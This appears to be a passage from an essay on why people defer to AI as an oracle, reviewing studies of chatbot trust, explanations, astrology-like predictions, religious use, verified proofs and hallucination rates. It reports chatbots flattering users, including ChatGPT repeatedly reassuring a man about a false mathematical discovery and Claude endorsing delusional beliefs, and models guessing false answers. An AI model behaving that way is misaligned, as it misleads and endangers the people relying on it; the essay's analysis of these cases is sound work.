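Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational manner weakens this negative stereotype. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the more conversational version more, apparently because they were less inclined to think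 of it as a mere machine.

Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random, so it caused the extra trust. The role of the stereotype is less certain because they measured it but didn't vary it. If they are right, their finding complicates the comparison with Boyer's diviners, whose answers gain trust by seeming to come from no person. Here people trusted a chatbot more when it seemed less like a machine, which is closer to how they might come to trust a kind doctor.

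The experiment also tested ways to prompt people to check the information. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to press a button to verify the answer before they could continue, some could press it if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone didn't reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it. Sceptical people may have been more likely to do so, so the button may not have caused all of the drop in trust in that group.

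Sundar told McVerry that a chatbot's reply seems tailored because it is so specific to the user's question. That is plausible, but the experiment varied conversational style, and a friendly reply can be generic. A better test would keep the tone constant and vary only whether the answer mentions the user's circumstances.

Comparing chatbots with search engines makes it easier to study the effect of seeing a single answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a search might turn up conflicting sources and give people a reason to pause, but their experiments didn't include a search engine. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, that come closer to this comparison. In some of them, people received the same facts either as an AI digest or as links to sources. Those who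 used AI spent less time with the sources and later wrote shorter advice with fewer facts.

An AI digest seems to reduce the effort people make even when its content is no different. But these experiments measured what people learned, not whether they accepted errors. Machines that supply answers also gave people false confidence before chatbots existed. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things.

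### How much of this needs an oracle?

If people see AI as an oracle, they should give its advice more weight than a competent human's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* provides a rough comparison from 129 datasets. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards an adviser who sounded poor, 37% towards one described neutrally and 48% towards one who sounded good. Logg and colleagues' participants moved 45% of the way towards a computer's advice, which is close to the figure for a good adviser and well below the 100% expected of someone who thought the computer was infallible.

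Marcoccia and colleagues think their participants deferred to AI far more than people usually defer to advice. The comparison is difficult because a person can move a guess about someone's weight 45% of the way toward the advice, but has to choose either a green turtle or a brown one. Many participants also had no answer of their own, and people in that position can defer almost completely without believing the adviser has special powers, as they do when they follow a stranger's directions in an unfamiliar town.

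The advisers people say they prefer can also differ from the ones they follow. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict if and how it is used*, people who forecast world events said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. These preferences made no difference to how persuasive they found the advice. They responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them. A confident tone also mattered in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, but it is not unique to oracles.

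People also relied too much on automation long before conversational AI. Marcoccia and colleagues connect their results to research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's recommendations and to check them less as trust grows. Cockpit warning systems can produce this bias even though they only report on the aircraft, so habit and a wish to save effort may explain much of what looks like reverence for AI.

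Experiments on conspiracy beliefs come closest to isolating the effect of the AI label. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a language model, which argued against it using evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. People may have changed their minds because they saw the model as an impartial authority or because its arguments were good.

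Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, a study of 955 people. Everyone talked to a language model, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was a human expert. The conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs in both groups, with no significant difference between them. This control is better than the one in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where the two partners also behaved differently.

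The result is strong evidence that an AI can persuade people without being seen as an AI. It doesn't rule out an effect of authority, because a human expert has authority too. A comparison with an ordinary stranger would test that better. The dialogues also gave people reasons to weigh. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her partner is lying and gets only a yes or no has no argument to assess, so her beliefs about the source may matter much more.

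## Do people believe AI has hidden or superhuman knowledge?

A user who thinks a chatbot knows more than she does is usually right. A current model can answer questions about tax law, Portuguese grammar and kidney disease, and few people know much about all three. Hidden-knowledge attribution is the further belief that an AI knows things its data couldn't support.

One way to tell the two beliefs apart is to ask whether the AI's information could contain the answer. Suppose a woman gives a chatbot a year of messages from her boyfriend. It may notice a pattern in them that she had missed, such as that he changes the subject whenever she mentions moving in together. If she asks what he is thinking at this moment, the chatbot can only guess. Some questions can't be answered with any amount of data. *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do*, Rozenshtein's interview with the legal scholar about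 his book *Imperfect Oracle*, gives examples of what AI can't predict, including revolutions, cultural hits and the toss of a coin.

### Does mystery give AI authority?

Keane and Tewari argue in Fortune that people see AI as having authority partly because it is opaque, as was true of random oracles such as the Ram Shalaka. Cheng and colleagues write that people describe AI as "opaque and mysterious, yet all-knowing".

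In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) calls a process opaque when the person making a decision can't follow its steps in time. An opaque source can still be a good one. Schliesser points out that physicists have long used simulations that were inscrutable in practice (*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, 2026).

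*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that people may have little reason to trust an opaque system, since they can never fully predict what it will do. This is compatible with Keane and Tewari's position, which describes how people react, whether or not they have good reason to. If Keane and Tewari are right, people should defer more to a system when it seems harder to explain, even if its answers stay the same, and explaining the system should weaken its authority.

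Most of the evidence suggests that people trust AI more when it is explained to them. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found that people trusted AI systems slightly more when the systems were more explainable. The correlation was about 0.2, so explainability accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased both people's trust in an AI and their sense of understanding it. Each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with about 0.68 points more trust.

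*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a small study of specialists who look for brief arousals in sleep recordings, found a larger difference. The specialists' trust averaged 7.3 for an AI that gave no reasons and 8.8 for one that did. They gave their own manual scoring 8.4, and the researchers took the higher score for the AI as a sign of misplaced trust. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, visual explanations made a system seem more reliable but didn't significantly increase trust.

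These results count against a general rule that mystery creates authority, but they don't settle the matter. An explanation, even a false one, can persuade people to trust a system without making it any less opaque. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) compared verdicts with and without explanations on news headlines and trivia, and found that deceptive systems that gave explanations convinced people more than honest ones did.

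The studies that Atf and Lewis combined also mostly left out generative AI, and the sleep specialists were doing a technical job, while Keane and Tewari are more interested in moral questions, such as whether it is all right to lie to protect someone's feelings. Researchers could test their claim by giving two groups the same answer to a moral question, then telling one group that engineers can trace how the AI produced it and the other that nobody can, but none of these studies did that.

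A chatbot's authority may also come from how well it holds a conversation. In a keynote talk, *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, the linguist Mark Dingemanse (2026) argues that language models fit people's preferences for interaction so well that first-time users are typically enchanted, although users still have to interpret and check the answers. Liao and Sundar's experiment supports this explanation better than the one based on opacity, because people trusted false health information more when the chatbot was more conversational.

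### Who finds AI magical?

The best evidence for Keane and Tewari's view comes from research on people who know little about AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. Most people in several groups surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at knowledgeable customers.

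In one study, a representative sample of 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test about AI. They also rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do tasks such as planning a date or making up a funny story. On average, people who answered ten more questions correctly scored about 0.9 points lower on the seven-point scale of how magical they found AI. People who scored lower on the test also had a stronger preference for the AI, and a statistical analysis linked part of this preference to finding AI magical.

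People who find AI magical don't necessarily think it is more capable. In another study, of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who knew less about AI felt more awe towards it, but also feared it more and rated it as less capable. Their view only partly fits the oracle archetype, which combines mystery with superior knowledge. However, the study measured perceived ability at tasks such as composing a song and flying a plane, so it doesn't show how much they would trust AI's answers.

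"Magical" is also ambiguous. A sceptic who had seen a chatbot invent a court case could agree with one of the statements, that AI "seems to conjure answers out of thin air".

The last study tested the explanation better because it varied the tasks. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while those who knew more were keener on it for tasks that need only qualities people think machines share, such as logic. So people who scored low on AI knowledge weren't simply rating AI higher for everything. However, the study didn't change how much participants knew, so a third factor could explain both their scores and how keen they were on AI.

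Chen and colleagues used a video to teach people how a language model predicts words, but this made no overall difference to how often they accepted a fictional LLM's answers. Learning how AI works may therefore make it seem less magical without making people less likely to follow its answers. Companies also have a reason to preserve the impression of magic. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) suggests that stressing AI's magic can encourage people to adopt it, but may also lead them to overestimate what it can do.

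### Sham predictions

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, tested belief in predictions more directly. They had 238 people fill in astrology and personality questionnaires and play a simulated investment game. Each person then received three made-up predictions about their future investing, one supposedly from an AI, one from astrology and one from a personality test. Half the participants, chosen at random, received positive predictions, and the other half received negative ones.

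People who received a positive AI prediction rated its validity at about 5.1 out of 7. The table shows how other factors changed this rating.

| Difference | Change in rated validity |
|---|---|
| Prediction came from astrology rather than AI | −0.66 |
| Prediction came from a personality test rather than AI | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Prediction was negative rather than positive | −1.19 |
| Paranormal belief one standard deviation higher | about +0.4 |
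| Attitude to AI one standard deviation more positive | about +0.3 |
| Interest in investing one point higher, out of five | +0.27 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that participants generally found the sham predictions convincing. This is true of the positive predictions, but by the same estimates a negative AI prediction would score about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. Whether a prediction was positive mattered more than whether it came from AI or astrology. Croesus and Rutilianus also interpreted what they heard in the most favorable way.

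People who believed the astrological prediction were more likely to believe the AI's, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, personality and several other traits. Lee and colleagues see this as "rational superstition", in which people trust AI for much the same reasons they trust a horoscope. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to whatever a researcher shows them. The experiment didn't include a prediction from an obviously worthless source, such as a dice roll, which would have revealed this habit.

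The participants also had some reason to trust the AI. They had just played an investment game, and a computer could in principle learn something about a person's investing from the way she plays. The experiment can't distinguish overrating this plausible method from believing that a machine can see the future.

More analytical thinkers were no more sceptical of AI's predictions, and people who said they were familiar with AI believed them about as much as everyone else. The second result fits poorly with the idea that people revere AI because they don't understand it, but it relies on people's ratings of their own familiarity, whereas Tully and colleagues tested what people knew.

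### God and the machine

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported that thinking about God made people more willing to take AI's advice. Their eight experiments involved 2,462 people and choices that ranged from films to dental procedures. People might respond this way if they saw AI as something like a god, but Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, so they rely less on human advisers. They also tested whether the effect occurred because God and AI both seem mysterious, and found no support for that.

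Thinking about God may not make people more accepting of AI. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the original study's five online experiments. FORRT's online register of replications lists the attempt as a failure under *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. In four of the five replications, the correlation between thinking about God and relying on AI was 0.03 or less, where 0 means no relationship.

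In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024), who ran the original experiments, pointed to how well participants had followed the instructions and to their existing attitudes to AI. Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments, so they haven't refuted the whole paper. But *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two large replications, with 1,104 people in total, that also failed to reproduce an earlier finding about reminders of God, which had come from nine studies. It would be unwise to build a theory of AI's authority on these experiments.

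Surveys of religious people's habits have given more consistent results. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found in two surveys of 695 Americans that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Churches, however, have been wary of AI advice, and Pope Leo XIV warned in 2026 against relying on AI as an oracle.

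Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they ask everyone for it more often. Zheng and colleagues asked about 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI, and this general habit accounted for most of the link in both surveys. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. Seeing AI as human-like and respecting authority in general didn't clearly explain any more of the link once the analysis included the other factors. People can ask a chatbot for moral advice without thinking it is omniscient.

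Even this explanation is tentative, because people answered the questions about prayer, other advisers and chatbots on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". People who tend to choose high frequencies whatever the question would strengthen all of the correlations.

AI might also compete with religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about recent advances in either AI or other sciences. Reading about AI reduced religious conviction. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature. They asked whether people associated AI with discovering and applying those laws, which they acknowledge is a different question, because they feared that asking directly would influence the answers.

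### Cards, stars and spirits

Some products openly offer AI divination. A typical AI tarot app draws cards at random and has a language model write a reading that fits the user's question, and astrology apps do the same with a birth chart. Because nobody chooses the cards, the random draw preserves the detachment that Boyer thinks makes divination credible. But the model interprets the cards for the user, whereas a vague diviner's client had to help with the interpretation.

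Using an AI fortune-telling app is weak evidence that someone believes in it. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 30% of Americans said they consulted astrology, tarot cards or a fortune teller at least once a year, but most of them did it just for fun. Many people who ask a chatbot for a horoscope probably do too.

Zheng and colleagues write that millions of people have used religious chatbots, the "godbots" that Keane discusses, to explore religious teachings or to confess. These users don't accept every claim to authority. In 2024 Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" and removed its clerical title within two days, after a public backlash. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which exposure to robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment.

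Other people use ordinary chatbots to try to reach spirits. *An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026) discusses journalist Sam Kestenbaum's *Harper's* report on Americans who say they summon beings with names such as Nova and Verya through ChatGPT. They mostly don't think the machine is alive. They believe the spirits were always there and that a chatbot can be a channel to them, like a Ouija board or an AM radio. ChatGPT fills the Pythia's role of passing on messages, so it wouldn't need any knowledge of its own.

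One man in Mississippi says he had been hearing from Verya for years before ChatGPT existed. If so, the chatbot didn't give him the belief. According to Kestenbaum, ChatGPT makes messages come faster, since a spirit board can take all night to spell one out and ChatGPT writes several paragraphs at once. A believer can therefore collect far more apparent confirmation than before.

### People who think they have been told a secret

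In more serious cases, users have come to believe that a chatbot was revealing a truth that almost nobody else knew. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. He asked ChatGPT a question about pi, and over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation he became convinced that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to doubt the theory after describing it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

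Brooks kept looking for reasons to doubt, but he took most of his doubts to the chatbot he was doubting, which is like asking the Pythia whether she is reliable. A second chatbot was a better check because it had taken no part in the long conversation. AI does now make real mathematical discoveries, so the idea wasn't absurd, but a mathematician could have tested it.

Press reports like this one can show in detail how a belief grew, particularly when the journalist has the full conversation. They can't show how common such beliefs are, because reporters look for striking stories. They also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, since some of these people might have become deluded anyway.

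Clinical research so far adds only limited evidence to the press reports. In 2025 Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined 17 reported cases and found recurring themes, including a revelation about the nature of reality and a belief that the AI was sentient or divine. But the cases came largely from the media, so the study can't independently confirm the press reports. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark used better evidence, the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. They found 38 patients whose use of chatbots might have harmed them, most often by making delusions worse. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the records probably miss some cases. But the patients were already ill, and the records can't prove that chatbots caused the harm.

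Company logs cover many more people in much less depth. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and it doesn't separately count those who thought ChatGPT was telling them secrets.

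*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and co-authors, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of disempowering the user in fewer than one in a thousand. In some of these, Claude emphatically endorsed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a grand identity. Conversation logs seldom show what the user believed later. The danger seems small for most users, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a rate this low means many such conversations.

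### Claude 4's mystical conversations

A chatbot can also produce mystical language when no human is involved. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, nearly all of the conversations turned to consciousness and the nature of existence. Within 30 turns, most had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, and the copies exchanged thanks, Sanskrit words, emoji and sometimes nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state the conversations tended to settle into. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a task or role.

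The summary above Keane and Tewari's article says Anthropic's engineers "did not train for or predict" this pattern. It can be explained without a hidden source of knowledge. The model learned from a great deal of spiritual writing, and later training made it warm and agreeable. If each copy agrees with the last message and goes slightly further, a mild interest in consciousness can become rapture in 30 turns. Anthropic hasn't established that this is the cause, but nothing in the conversations required knowledge that the model couldn't have learned from its training text.

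The finding does matter to people who receive messages from Nova or Verya. They may take a chatbot's unexpected talk of awakening as a sign that something is speaking through it, but Anthropic's experiment shows that a model can produce such talk with no person in the conversation. The experiment doesn't show how often chatbots lead people into such talk, because two copies of one model may encourage each other far more than a person would, and most users have a task in mind. Researchers could find out by checking logs of long conversations to see whether the user or the model brought up spirits first.

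## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found by working with Claude. No human had known a proof before. People who think an AI can know more than any human are therefore sometimes right, and they have to work out which of its answers to accept. The proof is the easiest case, because people can accept it without trusting Claude.

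### A proof that computers can check

Finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. Few people could quickly say which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do, regardless of where the numbers came from.

A long proof in ordinary prose is hard to check because experts have to read it and may miss a gap. Alpöge and Claude's proof took up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

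The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the hypothesis was correctly stated, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that every step was valid. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published these four checks for AI-written proofs nine days earlier.

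A computer can verify every line of a proof of the wrong theorem, so the checks on the theorem's statement matter most to anyone who suspects a trick. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the definition of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit his proof. The communities put that definition in a separate file and used two independent programs to compare it with the theorem in his code. They also ran several proof checkers written in different programming languages, because a fault in one was unlikely to appear in all of them.

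Andrew Sutherland of MIT had run many of these checks on the day of the release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended on only three standard assumptions. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever starts them, so using an AI to run them need not make the checks circular. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same file.

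Someone who accepts the proof still has to trust that experts read a definition correctly and that the proof-checking programs don't share a fault. Both are much easier to assess than a language model's claim. Most people can't read Lean, so they defer to the mathematicians who ran the checks. Allan Brooks, who thought he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, had little more than a chatbot's assurance that it was real.

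Few everyday answers come with anything as strong as a Lean proof, but users can check many of them in weaker ways, such as by running the code a chatbot writes or opening the page it cites. When checking is easy and a mistake would do little harm, provisionally accepting an answer carries little risk.

### Reliable about what?

Croesus tested his oracles on a fact about the present and then relied on them to plan a war. A better test uses the kind of question people will later ask. CASP, a contest for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, works this way. Entrants predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, about two-thirds of the predictions from DeepMind's AlphaFold were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements. Biologists then had good reason to rely on AlphaFold for similar proteins, even if they couldn't follow how it worked, but no new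 reason to rely on DeepMind's other systems for unrelated tasks such as legal advice.

A general chatbot is harder to test because people ask it every kind of question. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls an LLM a "lossy encyclopedia" because it compresses a huge number of facts and loses some of them. He advises users to develop a sense of when the missing detail matters. A model may explain very well why two countries signed a treaty but misstate a minor clause.

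Cunningham (2025), in *A Question-answering Model of LLM Capabilities*, predicts that people will consult a chatbot when they don't know an answer but expect that someone else does and has documented it publicly. This is also a fairly good rule for when to defer to one. The rule doesn't cover the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody had documented a proof, but people could check the answer.

Even on documented facts, models differ greatly in how they respond when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to a factual question when it could have declined. It published a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates for three other models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

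To see what these rates mean for a user, suppose each model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. In practice, the models wouldn't all get the same number right.

| Model | Guesses when it can't answer correctly | False answers | Questions declined | Share of its answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 177 | 123 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 150 | 150 | 18% |
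| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 33 | 267 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 12 | 288 | 1.7% |

Someone who believed every answer would pick up about one false answer for every four true ones from a model like Astra, and one for every 58 from a model like Argon. Yet Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second of all models overall and found it strong in science, so a very capable model can still guess.

A low guessing rate isn't enough reason to defer to a model, because a model could achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. Which model is better also depends on the user's purpose. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may prefer a guess to no answer, while a nurse looking up a dose is much better off with "I don't know".

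### Should an authority replace your own reasons?

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), a book about trusting other people's beliefs, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. The idea, which she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, applies when someone conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself. If this also holds for AI, a user with good evidence that an AI is more reliable than she is on some subject shouldn't treat its answer as just one consideration among several.

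On yes-or-no questions, overruling an AI improves a user's accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than half of the questions she overrules. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 questions, and the user would be right on 60 by herself. If she always follows the AI, she gets 90. If she overrules it on the 20 questions where she feels surest, and the AI was right on 15 of those, she gains 5 correct answers and loses 15, which leaves her with 80. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did not pick well enough, and lost accuracy when they disagreed with the model.

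The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to full deference because a person who has set aside her own reasons can't recognise an outrageous answer. Ask Delphi approved of genocide if it made everyone happy, and a user who had fully deferred to it would have had to agree. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers whose opinions are evidence to weigh.

A defender of Zagzebski can reply that an outrageous answer is evidence that the source isn't an authority on that subject. The user's own reasons would then help her decide whether to trust the source, even if they no longer helped her decide the question itself. This reply works well for Ask Delphi's worst verdicts, but less well for a wrong date or dose, which usually looks just like a right one.

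Zagzebski's condition is also easier to meet with human specialists. A patient can reasonably judge that a cardiologist knows more about hearts than she does, and she has a rough idea of where the cardiologist's expertise ends. With a chatbot, she would have to make a separate judgement for each kind of question. She may also know something relevant that the chatbot doesn't. If it recommends a drug that once gave her a rash, she should tell it about the rash and ask again rather than disregard her own experience.

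### Can a machine be an authority?

Zagzebski wrote about people, who have beliefs and can be conscientious about them. It isn't clear that an AI can do either. Rico Hauswald defends the possibility of AI authorities in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), arguing that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They think a person and an AI can together form an authority if the person uses the AI skilfully.

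The disagreement matters more when the user needs reasons as well as an answer. A student who wants the boiling point of ethanol needs only the right number, and a reliable system can supply it whether or not it understands chemistry. A patient choosing between two treatments also needs to know what would change the recommendation, so she needs a source that can give its real reasons.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in trusting a process they can't follow, as long as they have evidence that it is reliable, such as tests against known results or a history of success. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had evidence that it did.

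A case Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows the weakness of relying on a track record alone. Researchers had trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers decided against using the most accurate program, a neural network, because it could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

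The network would have done well in a test on past patients, because those patients had received the extra care. A system that is reliable in testing can become unreliable once people start acting on its answers. Companies also replace their models every few months, so users often know more about last year's model than about the one they are using.

### Chatbots as the default source of facts

Most people look things up in whatever source others treat as dependable, without first studying its track record. Although he co-wrote a sceptical book called *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that a chatbot could be that source in about a decade. *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a talk in which Narayanan predicted that people would take "virtually all" factual questions, such as who is running for political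 office, to chatbots.

Narayanan's two main reasons were that chatbots no longer depend on a language model alone, since they can search the web, retrieve documents and write code to analyse data, and that well-known errors, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", have become rare. He also expects attitudes to change as they did with Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and now treat as much more authoritative. He added that he wasn't calling the change inevitable or good.

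The philosopher Dan Williams is more enthusiastic in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026). *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his main claim, that social media moved influence from experts to the masses while LLMs "shift influence back towards expert opinion". According to the news site Hvylya, Williams thinks LLMs can do this better than human experts because they answer people's idiosyncratic questions, respond patiently to doubt and don't condescend.

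Some evidence supports the optimists. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims.

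Whether it is sensible to rely on a chatbot depends partly on what a person would use instead, as Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* In experiments he describes, people who used ChatGPT to explore topics such as crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and did about as well as people who searched the internet. Chatbots did as well as or better than texts from bodies such as the World Health Organization in some studies, and worse in others. Most of this research used versions of ChatGPT that are now old.

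Elections, Narayanan's own example, show how deferring to an AI could go wrong. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. 48% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A partisan source can still be right, and NewsGuard, which sells labels for news sources, benefits when people worry about those sources.

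*Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post report on an obscure one-person website that became a key source for chatbots' answers about the American midterms. The owner meant no harm, but some of the site's mistakes appeared in those answers. ChatGPT cited the site far less after the Post raised the issue. Chua is more worried that a propagandist no longer needs an audience and only has to get an AI system to treat a site as a good source.

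Williams acknowledges other problems, including that expert opinion is often biased or wrong and that LLMs might reduce the diversity of views in society. A mistake in a source that everyone consults reaches more people than a mistake in one newspaper, and fewer people have a different source that might correct it.

In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to weaken experts, which sounds like the opposite of Williams's view. Page's example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered a critic by saying that he himself was a doctor and a scientist. Page and Williams could both be right, because a chatbot can spread what most experts agree on and also help a layperson question one expert who relies on his status.

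### Predictions that work as commands

The facts Narayanan has in mind are already settled when someone asks about them, but the future is not, as Carissa Véliz argues in *Prophecy* (2026). In the *Computer Says Maybe* podcast episode *Beware the AI Prophets*, she describes a prediction as a command disguised as a description.

In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) argues that facts belong to the past and present, so a prediction is at best an educated guess. People also usually predict for a purpose. Someone who tells a friend that it will rain may be suggesting that they stay in. When powerful people make predictions, other people's belief can make them come true. If a technology executive says that AI will soon do everyone's job, companies may buy AI and reorganise around it, and the forecast then looks accurate. Véliz says that believing predictions uncritically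 "amounts to obeying in advance". She recommends asking who is making a prediction, who benefits if people believe it and what evidence supports it.

Véliz's rain example suggests a limit to the argument. She imagines an app with accurate odds, so when it gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. She accepts that such a forecast can be a very good guess, and it is reasonable to plan a picnic around it. The forecast doesn't affect the weather, so users can check the app's accuracy by comparing its forecasts with what happens.

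Her argument is strongest when the forecast is about people and someone has the power to act on it. Suppose a bank's algorithm assesses 200 applicants, and the bank lends to the 100 with the best scores. The bank will learn how many of those 100 repay but not how many of the others would have, so its confidence in the algorithm rests on only half of the applicants. If the algorithm is wrong about a rejected applicant, the bank's records won't show the mistake, and he may find it harder to pay his other debts without the loan.

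Other predictions prevent the events they forecast. If engineers warn that a dam will fail and the town repairs it, the warning was useful even though the dam holds. Forecasts do change behaviour, as Véliz says, but the change doesn't always serve the forecaster or bring about the event.

### Answers that nobody understands

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett worry about scientists deferring to AI, even though scientists may be better able than bank customers to test what it tells them. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they identify four roles that scientists imagine for AI. One is the Oracle, which would read more papers than any person could, summarise them objectively and suggest new hypotheses.

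Messeri and Crockett warn that relying on AI could lead scientists to produce more research while understanding less, and to think they understand more than they do. For example, a laboratory might ask an AI for the 50 most promising ideas in its field and test them all. The scientists could believe they had covered the field when they had tested only the ideas that the AI's data and methods favoured. If every laboratory used similar systems, they would all miss the same ideas.

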